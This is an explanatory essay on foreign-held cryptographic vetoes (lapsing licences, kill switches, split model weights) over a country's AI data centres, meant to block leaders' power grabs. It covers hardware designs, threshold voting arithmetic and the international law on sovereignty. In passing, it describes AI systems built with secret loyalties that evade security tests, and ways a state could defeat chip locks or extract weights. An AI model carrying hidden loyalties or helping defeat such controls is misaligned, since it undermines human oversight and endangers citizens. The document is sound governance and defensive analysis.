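# Foreign-held vetoes over domestic AI compute and the sovereignty of host states

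## What is a foreign-held veto over AI compute?

A foreign-held veto over AI compute is the power of someone outside a country to stop or refuse the use of AI data centres inside it. "AI compute" means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. People have suggested such foreign controls for several reasons, but the one considered here is to prevent a country's own leaders from using AI compute to take or keep power illegitimately (a "power grab"). No country has adopted a veto for that purpose, so people arguing about it rely on proposals, analogies, and foreign controls that exist for other reasons.

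Suppose a president has lost an election and does not intend to leave. Soldiers and civil servants are wavering, but AI systems in a handful of national data centres now do much of their work. The president orders the centres to track the opposition, draft emergency decrees and direct police drones. However, the chips need a cryptographic approval, called an operating licence, which a retired judge in another country must renew every few weeks. After reading the news, she does not renew it, and the chips stop when the current licence expires.

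The host state is the country where the data centres stand, and the president leads the host government. The judge is the keyholder, meaning a person, body or government whose approval the compute needs, or who can order it to stop. Her own government, called the keyholder's government, has legal power over her and may have different aims, such as a trade deal with the president. The arrangement exists to protect the host state's citizens, but they never elected the judge, and they too lose whatever services ran on those chips.

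The scene flatters the idea, of course. It ends before the president sends soldiers and engineers into the data centre.

### Models, weights and chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, treat AI as the product of three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. People supply the expertise to combine them. Training a model on vast amounts of data produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights. In deployment, chips use those weights to run the model on tasks, often with many copies working at once. Training uses the most compute of any part of development and historically dominated spending on AI infrastructure, though Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* suggests that running models and continuing research now take a growing share.

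A veto over training alone would come too late to restrain the president in the scene, because the model already exists and he only needs somewhere to run it. People can also copy the model's weights, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. A lock on one set of data centres therefore restrains him only while he has no comparable set elsewhere.

That is also why proposals focus on chips. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to control, while chips are physical objects. Outsiders can detect a large cluster, measure its capacity and keep people away from it, and a small number of firms dominate key steps in making the chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts this year's spending on compute clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion, or about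 2 percent of US GDP, and worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion. Machines on that scale can't be replaced quickly, which makes a lock on them more powerful and also gives a government more reason to break it.

### Why compute might matter for a power grab

Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the fullest statement of the worry in its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The report starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to carry weapons, officials to implement orders, and workers to keep the economy going, any of whom can refuse.

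Tom Davidson, one of the report's three authors, distinguished military coups from executive coups in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025). In a military coup, officers use force to replace the government. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that plotters succeed by convincing the rest of the military that the outcome is already settled. This is why they capture radio stations, and why a minority of the forces can win. In an executive coup, which is slower, a leader already in office fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nothing checks the leader's power, as happened over many years in Venezuela. Mature democracies have resisted military coups well, but executive coups somewhat less well.

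Forethought claims that sufficiently advanced AI removes the need for human helpers, and describes three routes. Leaders could replace personnel with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone, most likely the head of an AI project, could build systems with secret loyalties that pass every security test and act later. Or a few people could keep the strongest capabilities in hacking, strategy and weapons design to themselves. In one of the report's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict. No conspiracy is needed at that stage, because the head of state only has to make the reasonable request that the armed forces obey their commander-in-chief.

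The historical part of this argument rests on a record that includes more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. The AI part is a forecast, argued through scenarios, about systems that Forethought, writing in April 2025, considered far beyond those that existed then. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their models internally, also concludes that a small group could do what once took many conspirators, but agreement between analysts adds no new evidence. The basic mechanism still seems hard to dismiss, because replacing people who can refuse orders with machines that don't would remove an important check, whenever it happened.

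This replacement workforce needs chips to run and would stop working without them. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if each were as efficient as the human brain. A veto over compute would therefore put the possibility of human refusal back into the chain of command, because a keyholder could decline to sign, much as a colonel might once have declined to move his battalion.

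The veto would not restore all of it. Drones and robots can carry their own chips, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on building enforceable rules into AI hardware, calls the extension of such rules to military systems quite speculative. Sastry and colleagues add that specialised military models may need little compute. Partial coverage could also help a plotter. Davidson suggests that a plotter might need only 10 percent of the AI systems on his side, provided the other 90 percent do nothing in a crisis. If the president had a private reserve of unlocked compute, a keyholder who shut down everything else could end up helping him by making the other systems inactive.

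### Why the key would sit abroad

Forethought recommends that orders to military AI pass through several officials, or need approval from several senior ones, with possible judicial vetoes. These checks on a president are domestic, so the people who hold them live under the government they would be checking. It can dismiss them, arrest them, threaten their families, or pass a law that gives their keys to someone friendlier to it. An executive coup consists largely of doing such things to judges and legislators, and a leader who has captured the supreme court will not find a key-holding committee much harder to capture.

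Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still expects the safeguards to help, partly because some would be hard for one person to undo and partly because many leaders would try to seize power only if a clear chance arose. That seems right, and it means domestic keys are worth having. They are weakest in the worst case, where the leader is determined and already controls the police and the courts, and the foreign key is proposed for that case.

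Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a related arrangement, in which a group of democracies would build AGI together. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Half the project's data centres would be in the United States, and the leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches that could stop the compute on command. The stated purpose of the switches is to guard against the US breaking the agreement, for example by taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. Separately, the plan lists a lower risk of AI-enabled dictatorship among the advantages of an international project over a purely American one.

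Other proposals have less to do with coups. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers letting blocs of states disable much of one another's compute, which would give a country that is falling behind some bargaining power. Nobody would expect to use this power often. A plan described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* would give rival powers kill switches over new compute in case a US–China deal collapsed. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the power to set a chip's rules could belong to anyone from its owner to a quorum of states. The quorum resembles a threshold scheme because a minimum number of states must agree. None of these proposals has been implemented. A review of the field, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), notes a proposal to require approval from all or most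 of a set of governments before certain training could go ahead, and finds that nobody has implemented a detailed design.

### Three kinds of foreign control

Arguments about foreign vetoes often run together three things that differ in who wants them and why.

An agreed veto is a foreign-held veto that the host state accepts as a safeguard, including against its own future leaders. No such veto exists today, but the president's predecessors in the opening scene must have agreed to one.

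An exporter's control is a condition that a supplier country imposes for its own security, and such controls are becoming more common. Since November 19, 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required overseas data centres to hold an American licence if they supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). On November 30, Nvidia said that "neoclouds" outside the US, firms that rent out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A bill that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence package would go further and require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, but it was not yet law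 in early December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). These measures restrict who may use chips and help Washington find out where they are, but they don't give it a switch to shut down a running data centre. Nvidia denies that its chips contain such a switch in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

A foreign company or country has accidental supplier power when others depend on it. Yi, Nie and colleagues assembled a dataset of 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that US companies operate 48 percent of them, weighted by investment value as a proxy for computing capacity. The figure is approximate, but it means that American law could reach a great deal of compute in other countries through the firms that run it. China also has leverage, with roughly 90 percent of refining capacity for the rare earth minerals that chips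 and data centres need, according to an article in Just Security. Nobody designed these dependencies to restrain a president, and suppliers have no agreed rule for when a power grab would justify using them.

Exporters' controls and supplier power already exist, while the agreed veto is still an idea, so evidence about the first two applies only partly to the third. A host government angered by a tracker it never asked for might not resent a lock it had negotiated, though its anger makes the negotiation harder. Suspicion alone was enough to start a dispute in 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had backdoors, as PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* recounts.

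### The dispute, and what a veto would need

Supporters of a foreign veto first point to the keyholder's safety from the host government. If a judge in another country holds a key that the chips need to run, the president's police cannot arrest her and his parliament cannot remove her from her post. He has to persuade her, and she can refuse. Knowing this may deter a leader from attempting anything she would be likely to block.

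Critics object that the president has the buildings, the power lines, the chips and quite possibly the engineers, while the judge has none of them. The president can call the lock a foreign insult, take the data centres in the name of national independence, and start removing the lock or building replacements. Nvidia compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. As a chip seller, it has an obvious interest in making that argument, but plenty of governments would understand the objection. An article in Lawfare describes policy discussion in India, China, Japan and Canada moving towards AI sovereignty, meaning domestic control of the data, compute, talent and energy behind AI, and calls the trend troubling. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out a plan for shared kill switches but adds in a footnote, "Plausibly, the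 US wouldn't stand for this." It offers a milder version in which each founding member owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own.

Both sides can be right about the part they are looking at. Whether the veto protects anyone depends on at least five things:

1. It works technically. When the keyholder refuses, the chips stop, and enough of the country's compute sits behind the lock for that to matter.
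2. It survives seizure. The lock has to hold with soldiers in the building and skilled people trying to remove it, at least for as long as the power grab takes.
3. The keyholder is willing. She has to recognise a power grab while the facts are still in dispute, and then refuse a president who may be her country's ally, knowing that ordinary users will suffer too.
4. The keyholder is independent. Her own government must not be able to make her sign, or make her refuse for reasons of its own. The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models on US government orders is a reminder that governments do use such power over companies at home.
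5. The host consented, by a process its citizens would accept as theirs. Without that, the lock is an exporter's control under another name.

It is hard to meet all five conditions at once. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, a figure invented for illustration, and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 33 percent. But they aren't independent, and some of the links between them raise that chance while others lower it. A host that freely agreed to the lock is probably less likely to storm the data centre. But the harder the lock is to break, the more a host gives up by agreeing to it, so fewer hosts will agree.

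## How could someone abroad stop a data centre from running?

The idea of chips that won't start until several parties agree goes back to a few paragraphs in the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. Under what they call multiparty control, someone who wants to run a large job sends it to every party whose approval is required. Each party that approves adds a cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but any chip can check. The chips start once all of them have signed. The paper compares this to permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that stop anyone arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

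Sastry and colleagues were thinking about dangerous training runs, though, and they suggest regulators, independent auditors or an international body as signatories. A host government trying to break the lock would be a much stronger opponent, because it has an army and fines would not deter it.

They also warn that technical enforcement of this kind is "highly speculative", with its feasibility and robustness unproven, and think multiparty control may be justified only in extreme scenarios. Multiparty control could make it harder for one actor to do something drastic alone, but it also gives enormous power to every party with a veto, and they point to well-meant veto systems that ended up blocking their own goals. A mechanism for disabling chips remotely is also a target, and hackers or a misaligned AI system might gain control of it.

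### What the hardware can do now

Circuit designs for the idea have since appeared. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) described a lock that a manufacturer could deliver by updating a chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts it. He estimated that existing chips might support the lock within a year, and Nvidia's public documentation suggested that its H100 already had the necessary security features. But he conceded that, without new hardware, the lock would be vulnerable to physical attack.

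*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes to fix that weakness by building the lock into the chip thousands of times over. Each copy is a small circuit that controls an essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and stops performing it when permission expires. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without breaking the chip, whereas attackers in computer security usually need to succeed only once.

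*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a different method, called flexHEG. A separate "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can enforce rules about what the chip does. Both are sealed in an enclosure, and an attempt to break in wipes their secret keys and can also blow tiny fuses that ruin the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the processor could accept updates only from approved stakeholders, which could include a foreign government.

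Nobody can buy any of this yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and classed hardware off-switches as plausible but still in need of research and development. Multiparty control got the lowest rating, speculative, because no prototype exists. The review cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to spread. A programme that began today would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart (2024) were a little more hopeful about one version of flexHEG in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They thought engineers could design and test it in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. AI tools may shorten the design work, but the hardware still has to be made and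 installed.

A location check is the measure governments are closest to adopting. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats it as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. The chip-tracking bill now before Congress would give the Commerce Department a year to impose its requirement, according to the March 2026 text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). On-site inspections could be enough to meet that requirement. The American semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

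A location check doesn't stop a chip from running, but it does need a secret key inside the chip that the owner can't read, which a lock might also use. Foster's account therefore gives some reason to doubt industry claims that other chip mechanisms are infeasible. The support is limited, because answering a location request is far easier than withstanding attempts by the building's owner to defeat a lock.

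### A command to stop

A kill switch would let the judge in the opening scene shut down the data centre by sending a signed command after deciding that the president had gone too far. Cloud companies can already do something similar by suspending a customer's account, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates as deployable today. Suspension works only while the company, rather than the president, controls the machines.

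The command also has to be sent and reach the data centre. The centre keeps running if the president's engineers have cut the network, or if the judge hesitates, falls ill or waits to see what the courts decide. Soldiers who hold the building control every cable into it, so they can block her command or try to restart whatever she managed to stop. Similarly, Petrie rejects the off signal because nobody can reliably send one to shielded, disconnected chips in an unknown place.

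A command that destroyed the chips would need to get through only once. The flexHEG design described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* cuts the self-destruct mechanism off from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise, a stolen password could ruin billions of dollars' worth of machines.

A kill switch could stop the centre in seconds if the line is open and the keyholder is ready, and none of the other mechanisms can be relied on to work that fast.

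### A permission that runs out

An operating licence reverses the default, so that the chips stop unless somebody keeps them going. In Petrie's 2024 design it works like this:

1. The chip's owner sends the keyholder the chip's identity number.
2. The keyholder, if satisfied, returns a small signed file. It names the chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks by which a chip does its work.
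3. The chip checks the signature and the identity number, and makes sure that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
4. The chip counts down as it works. At zero it halts until it has another licence.

His sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for such a chip, the licence lasts just under a week.

In the 2025 design, each security circuit generates a fresh random number and accepts only a licence made for that number, so old licences cannot be reused. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. Soldiers who seized a data centre and unplugged the machines to move them somewhere safer would therefore need new licences before the machines could run again.

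Companies already sell something similar, such as Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain functions of a chip (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). This shows that the licensing step is practical, but Intel's customers don't normally use state laboratories to try to get round it. O'Gara and colleagues describe research on licences for AI chips as nascent.

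A licensed chip works until its allowance runs out and then stops, even if it is cut off from the network. A host therefore can't escape the veto by disconnecting, but a broken undersea cable can also shut down the chips of a host that has done nothing wrong. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time for repairs, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup.

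A lapsing licence differs most from a kill switch when the keyholder does nothing. A kill switch works only if someone sends the command at a particular moment, on evidence that people will still be disputing. A licence expires unless the keyholder renews it, so the chips stop even if the judge who holds the key is in hiding or stuck in a meeting with her lawyers. Anyone who wants to keep them running has to get a new signature from her each time the licence runs out.

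The host also depends on her in ordinary weeks. A strike at her office or a lost key would stop the chips just as a principled refusal would, and if someone destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would never run again. Petrie therefore wants encrypted backups in several countries. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a less strict kind of expiry, in which chips fall back to a restricted mode that still allows small clusters to work. That might keep a hospital's software running while the president's surveillance system stopped, but it would be very hard to build into early versions.

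The length of each licence determines which power grabs a refusal to renew it could affect. The flexHEG designers give three months as an example for their compulsory updates, and perhaps one month for the earliest versions. If the judge decided at a random moment, a three-month licence would have six weeks left on average, but a plotter who could choose his date would start the day after renewal. Six weeks is far too slow to affect a military coup, though it might be fast enough for an executive coup that takes years. Shorter licences reduce the delay but make accidents more likely. Petrie notes that an owner could also stockpile licences and keep using them after the supply stopped. He suggests making chips prove that they have used their old licences before the owner gets more.

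Once the host controls the building, a foreign veto depends on how well the chips resist tampering by their owners. Petrie designed his 2025 lock mainly to withstand a secret private project with about $1 billion to spend. A foreign veto is meant for what he calls the "ambitious" case, a state that openly attacks its own chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that a state's specialist laboratories could defeat the protection on individual chips but couldn't economically repeat the work on thousands of them. It recommends locks that leave evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, over locks that nobody can break.

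Evidence of tampering is little use against a president who has already sent in soldiers, because he isn't hiding anything, so the lock has to delay him. If, for illustration, a specialist team could unlock one chip a day, a hundred teams would need 100 days to unlock 10,000 chips, which may be longer than the crisis lasts. This estimate no longer holds if the host finds a software flaw that every chip shares, or if someone corrupted the design before the chips left the factory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) identifies forged licences as another risk.

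### Signatures on each large job

Under multiparty control, the original idea, keyholders must sign each job before it runs. An operating licence, by contrast, lets a chip run anything until the licence expires. Signing each job allows more selective control in principle, because the keyholders could refuse the president's new surveillance model and still approve the weather forecast.

To stop only certain jobs, someone abroad needs to know what each job is. Sastry and colleagues note that the details may be commercially or personally sensitive, and they suggest research into "zero-knowledge" proofs, which show that a statement about a job is true without revealing anything else. But some facts, such as the user's intentions, aren't in the computation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, which requires the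 same computation whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. Tracking a terrorist would probably also look much like tracking an opposition leader. And a rule about large jobs doesn't cover small ones, including many of the everyday tasks a government might give a trained AI system.

If the network goes down, jobs that have already started carry on, but new ones wait for their signatures. If every keyholder must sign, one who doesn't respond blocks the job, whereas in a threshold scheme any k of the n keyholders can approve it. Nobody has settled how long the chips should wait for a reply, or who chooses the keyholders. A host that controls the building can use whatever is already running, and a long job approved the week before could outlast the crisis. To run anything else without approval, the host would have to get past the chip's defences, as it would with a licence.

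The threshold could also apply to operating licences. Petrie suggested in 2024 that two-thirds of a group of approved regulators might sign each licence, mainly so that a thief who stole one key couldn't issue licences alone. Applying the threshold to licences looks more useful against a power grab, since it covers all the work on the chip and the chip still stops by default. O'Gara and colleagues list how to design such multi-party licensing as an open research question.

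### Weights that no country can open alone

The last mechanism locks the model rather than the machines. The developers encrypt the model weights, split the decryption key into parts and give one part to each country. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, sets the key as the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis. Two points determine a straight line, but one point gives no information about where the line crosses the axis. Similarly, six points determine a curve of the fifth degree, but five give no information about where it crosses. If each of nine countries holds one point, any six can recover the key and any five learn nothing about it. A related form of shared control protects the root key of the internet's address system.

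Chips have to be able to read a model to run it, so the lock matters most when somebody loads the model. After that, the model keeps working even if the host cuts the network or the foreign keyholders do nothing, until a restart or a move to other machines requires the key again. With split weights, keyholders can therefore stop the model by withholding the key only at those moments, unless the designers add a licence that expires.

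A host that seizes the building before the model is loaded gets files it can't read. If it seizes the building afterwards, it may be able to extract the weights. FlexHEG is meant to prevent this by encrypting weights before they leave a chip's enclosure, so that only other approved chips can read them. But this protection is more likely to fail than a compute lock. To run a large unauthorised workload, a host would have to unlock a great many chips, whereas *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that extracting a model might require compromising only one. A copied model also can't be recalled. And the lock covers only one model, so the president could still use his chips to run any other model he had.

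### MacAskill's nine founders

In January 2026, Forethought published the philosopher William MacAskill's plan for a shared AGI project, which combines kill switches with split weights. He modelled the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran communications satellites from the 1960s. The nine founding members would be the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries chosen for their place in the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). MacAskill leaves Taiwan out to improve the chances that China will join later. Other countries and large companies could also join later.

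Members would stop training frontier models independently, and the project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. The US would have 52 percent of the votes and the other founders a combined 15 percent. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

Half of the project's data centres would be in the US, partly to make the deal attractive to Washington. The project would give every founder's leadership access to kill switches. If technically feasible, it would also encrypt the model weights and distribute the parts among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. MacAskill intends both safeguards to guard against defection by the US.

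The voting rules show why he would want the switches and the split key. His draft treaty makes enforcing the project's agreements a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes. Members other than the US hold at most 48 percent, so they could never vote to enforce the agreement against the US without American consent. The switches and the split key avoid the need for that consent, which makes them look like the strongest parts of the plan, but oddly the draft treaty includes neither.

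MacAskill describes the note as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. He thinks the US might accept the terms in return for shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips, and under some pressure from countries that could withhold chipmaking equipment. He leaves open whether one leader could use the kill switches alone or several would have to agree.

### How many keys should it take?

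Each of the nine founders would hold one part of the key to the weights, and opening them would take two-thirds of the parts, or six. The US would therefore need five other founders to agree. Any four of the other eight could block it, because only five parts would be left.

Suppose any one of the nine members can use the kill switches to stop everything, and each has a 2 percent chance per year (an invented figure) of doing so wrongly, through a mistake, a quarrel or bad intelligence. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one wrongly shuts the project down in a given year is 1 − 0.98^9, or about 17 percent, which is roughly one year in six. If four members must agree, the chance falls to about 2 in 100,000. This is the sum of C(9, j) × 0.02^j × 0.98^(9−j) for every j from 4 to 9, where C(9, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of nine.

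Four looks like the obvious choice only if one ignores the cases where the members *should* stop the centre. Suppose a real power grab is under way in the host state, and each of the eight foreign members has a 30 percent chance of acting. This figure is again invented, and the members are again assumed to act independently. The table compares the two risks. The same figures apply to an operating licence, with refusals in place of stop commands.

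| Members who must agree to stop | Signatures a licence would need, out of nine | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance of a stop in a real power grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 17% | 94% |
| 2 | 8 | 1.3% | 74% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.06% | 45% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.002% | 19% |

Requiring a second member to agree cuts wrongful stops by more than nine-tenths and keeps most of the protection. Requiring four makes accidental stops almost impossible, but the veto then fails in about four out of five power grabs. Different guesses would change these numbers, but each extra person who has to agree would still make both wrongful and justified stops rarer.

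*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* covers this whole range of rules. If every state must sign, any one of them can demand concessions by threatening not to, and a state that had secretly freed its own chips could switch off everyone else's by refusing. If any one signature is enough, the chips stop only when all the states refuse. That rule wouldn't let anyone abroad stop the data centre if the host held a key, because the host could sign for itself. The paper's basic configuration is a compromise that requires unanimous consent for new rules and perhaps only a majority to extend the old ones when the members can't agree.

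These figures assume that members decide independently, but allies share intelligence, depend on the same trading partners and consult each other before doing anything drastic. Suppose that once in 100 years, on average, a false report reaches all nine members, and each has an even chance of acting on it. This would account for a quarter of each member's yearly chance of a wrongful stop, which stays at 2 percent. The chance that four or more wrongly stop the centre in a given year would rise from 2 in 100,000 to about 1 in 130, roughly 400 times higher.

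Shared pressure can also keep every member from objecting. The eight foreign founders in MacAskill's plan are all American allies or close security partners, so a threat from Washington over trade or defence would affect them all at once. In the extreme case, where the members always act together, every row of the table would show a 2 percent chance of a wrongful stop and a 30 percent chance of a rightful one. Extra keyholders help only if they have different reasons to say yes or no, and close allies may not.

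## Does a foreign veto breach the host country's sovereignty?

If the judge lets the licence lapse, the president will go on television and accuse a foreigner of violating his country's sovereignty. He could mean legal sovereignty, which is a state's right to make its own decisions without outside coercion, or practical control, which is the ability to keep the machines running when a foreign supplier or keyholder says no. A country that rents all its computing from a foreign cloud company has its legal rights intact but very little control. If a country has promised by treaty to respect a lock but employs engineers who can break it, it has limited its legal rights and kept much more control.

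A foreign veto deliberately takes some practical control away from the host state, since a veto that the host's president could override would be pointless. Whether it also breaks international law depends mostly on whether the host agreed to it.

### The rule against intervention

In the early 1980s the United States trained, armed and paid the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and laid mines in Nicaraguan ports. Nicaragua sued, and in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken the rule against intervention and several other rules.

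Under the Court's test, an intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion on a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. A veto that outsiders use against a president who won't leave office clearly concerns the political system. Whether it is coercive is harder to judge. The United States had also stopped economic aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90 percent and declared a trade embargo. Nicaragua argued that these measures added up to intervention, but the Court disagreed. It held that a state need not keep trading with another unless a treaty or another legal duty requires it.

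By that reasoning, a country that stops selling chips to the president is probably within its rights. A command that shuts down chips he already owns, on his own territory, looks much more like interference. A lapsing licence falls in between, because the judge only declines to sign a renewal, but the chips were designed to stop without one. The Court's judgment concerned mines and sugar, and it doesn't settle whether letting a licence lapse counts as interference.

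The rule applies only to states, not to private individuals. The Court held the United States responsible for supporting the contras but not for everything the contras did, because the evidence didn't show enough American control over them. So the rule might not cover a retired judge who decides on her own, but it would cover a government that told her what to decide.

Good motives do little to make intervention lawful. The Court found that states have no general right to support an opposition abroad, even one whose cause seems especially worthy. Only a government can invite foreign intervention, since hardly anything would remain of the rule against it if an opposition could too. This is a problem for a veto meant to stop power grabs, because the president is still the government, at least for now, and the people pleading with the judge to act are the opposition. If the host never consented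 to the veto, the judge would be in much the same legal position as any other foreigner who takes sides.

### What consent changes

The US Congress had accused Nicaragua's leaders of breaking promises about democracy that they made as they came to power in 1979. Considering this accusation, the International Court of Justice saw no obstacle to a state making a binding promise about its own elections. It reasoned that a state free to decide how to consult its people is also "sovereign for the purpose of accepting a limitation of its sovereignty in this field". Supporters of a veto can argue on the same grounds that a country that agrees to one is using its sovereignty, and that a keyholder who does only what the agreement allows isn't coercing anyone.

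Nicaragua's promises didn't meet the standard, though. The Court read them as a political pledge with no legal force. It also said that even a binding pledge would have been owed to the Organization of American States, the regional body that received it, so the United States had no right to enforce it alone. And no breach of such a promise could have justified force. A host's vague commitment to "democratic oversight of AI" would therefore do little to justify the judge's veto. She would need a treaty that names her, or the body she acts for, and specifies when she may refuse to sign.

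### Can one government bind the next?

The party to a treaty is the state, not the government of the day, so the president's objection that he never signed this one will make little difference in international law. In the Nicaragua case, for example, Nicaragua and the United States had signed a treaty of friendship and commerce in 1956. A revolution replaced Nicaragua's government in 1979, and the Court still applied the treaty in 1986, to the revolutionaries' benefit.

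Most such agreements, however, allow a party to withdraw. The 1956 treaty required a year's written notice, and on May 1, 1985 the United States gave notice and declared its embargo on the same day. The Court ruled that the embargo broke the treaty because the year had not ended. A president who renounced a veto treaty would therefore still be bound by it until the notice period ended. But the ruling came more than a year after the embargo began, which would be too slow to settle an immediate dispute over who controls the data centres.

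When a host can withdraw consent at will, the veto restrains its president only if the chips stay locked afterwards. If the treaty obliges the judge to release the chips as soon as the host asks, the president can ask on the morning of his coup, and the veto's only effect is that he has to reveal himself by asking. If the lock stays on after consent ends, it still restrains him, but it no longer has a legal basis, and his complaint about foreign interference becomes much stronger.

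A notice period is the obvious compromise. Suppose a president with a four-year term gives notice on his first day in office. Even a three-year notice period would free him from the veto for his last year, when he may be planning to ignore an election. Only a period of four years or more would cover his whole term. But that would also hold back a decent government that had just won an election by promising to leave the scheme. Its voters would have a fair grievance if they couldn't get what they voted for until after the next election, so no notice period satisfies both them and people worried about a coup.

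Short notice still has some value as a warning. An executive coup usually proceeds by small steps, each with an innocent explanation, while renouncing the veto would be a large and public one. The warning would be unreliable, since an honest nationalist might also renounce the veto.

### The comparison with constitutions

Supporters can reply that peoples often bind their future rulers. Term limits stop a popular president from standing again, and courts strike down laws that a majority wants. Few people regard this as a loss of sovereignty, because the government of the day isn't the sovereign. In *Securing Australia's Sovereignty* (2023), Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, defined sovereignty as the capacity of a people, acting through their government, to determine their own circumstances free of coercion. A leader who cancels an election prevents the people from acting through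 their government, so by this definition the judge might be defending the host's sovereignty when she stops him.

The objection is that a constitution's guardians are usually citizens of the country it governs. They live with the results of their decisions, they got their jobs through a domestic process, and the people can amend the constitution if they are dissatisfied with the guardians. None of this is true of a judge abroad.

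Several independent Caribbean countries still send their final appeals to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London. This precedent doesn't quite settle whether a foreign veto over AI compute breaches sovereignty, and critics of foreign control are unlikely to find it reassuring because it is inherited from empire. The London judges also apply the country's own law, publish their reasons and depend on local officials to carry out their rulings, which those officials could refuse to do. A foreign veto holder needs no one's cooperation inside the country, so a mistake would be much harder to resist.

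The constitutional argument seems sound, but it justifies only a veto that the people adopted roughly as they would adopt a constitution. A treaty that a few ministers negotiated in private would bind the state just as firmly in international law, but it would give citizens little reason to see the veto as their own decision.

### Pine Gap

Australia has consented to something similar for 60 years at Pine Gap, a ground station near Alice Springs for American satellites that intercept signals such as missile telemetry, radar and telephone calls. The roles are reversed from the opening scene, because the United States runs the system and Australia, as host, wants a say in how it is run. Pine Gap is a useful test of how much a host's formal consent is worth once somebody else controls the technology.

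A policy called "full knowledge and concurrence" governs the base. Marles told parliament that "full knowledge" means Australia has a detailed understanding of any foreign capability or activity on its territory. "Concurrence" means Australia approves of the capability being there, for purposes both countries have agreed. It doesn't necessarily mean approving each task. The Americans must consult Australia about any new purpose, or a significant change to an old one. The foreign ministry, DFAT, had given much the same definition in *Exchange of letters relating to Harold E. Holt Naval Communications Station* (2010), and called the policy an expression of Australian sovereignty.

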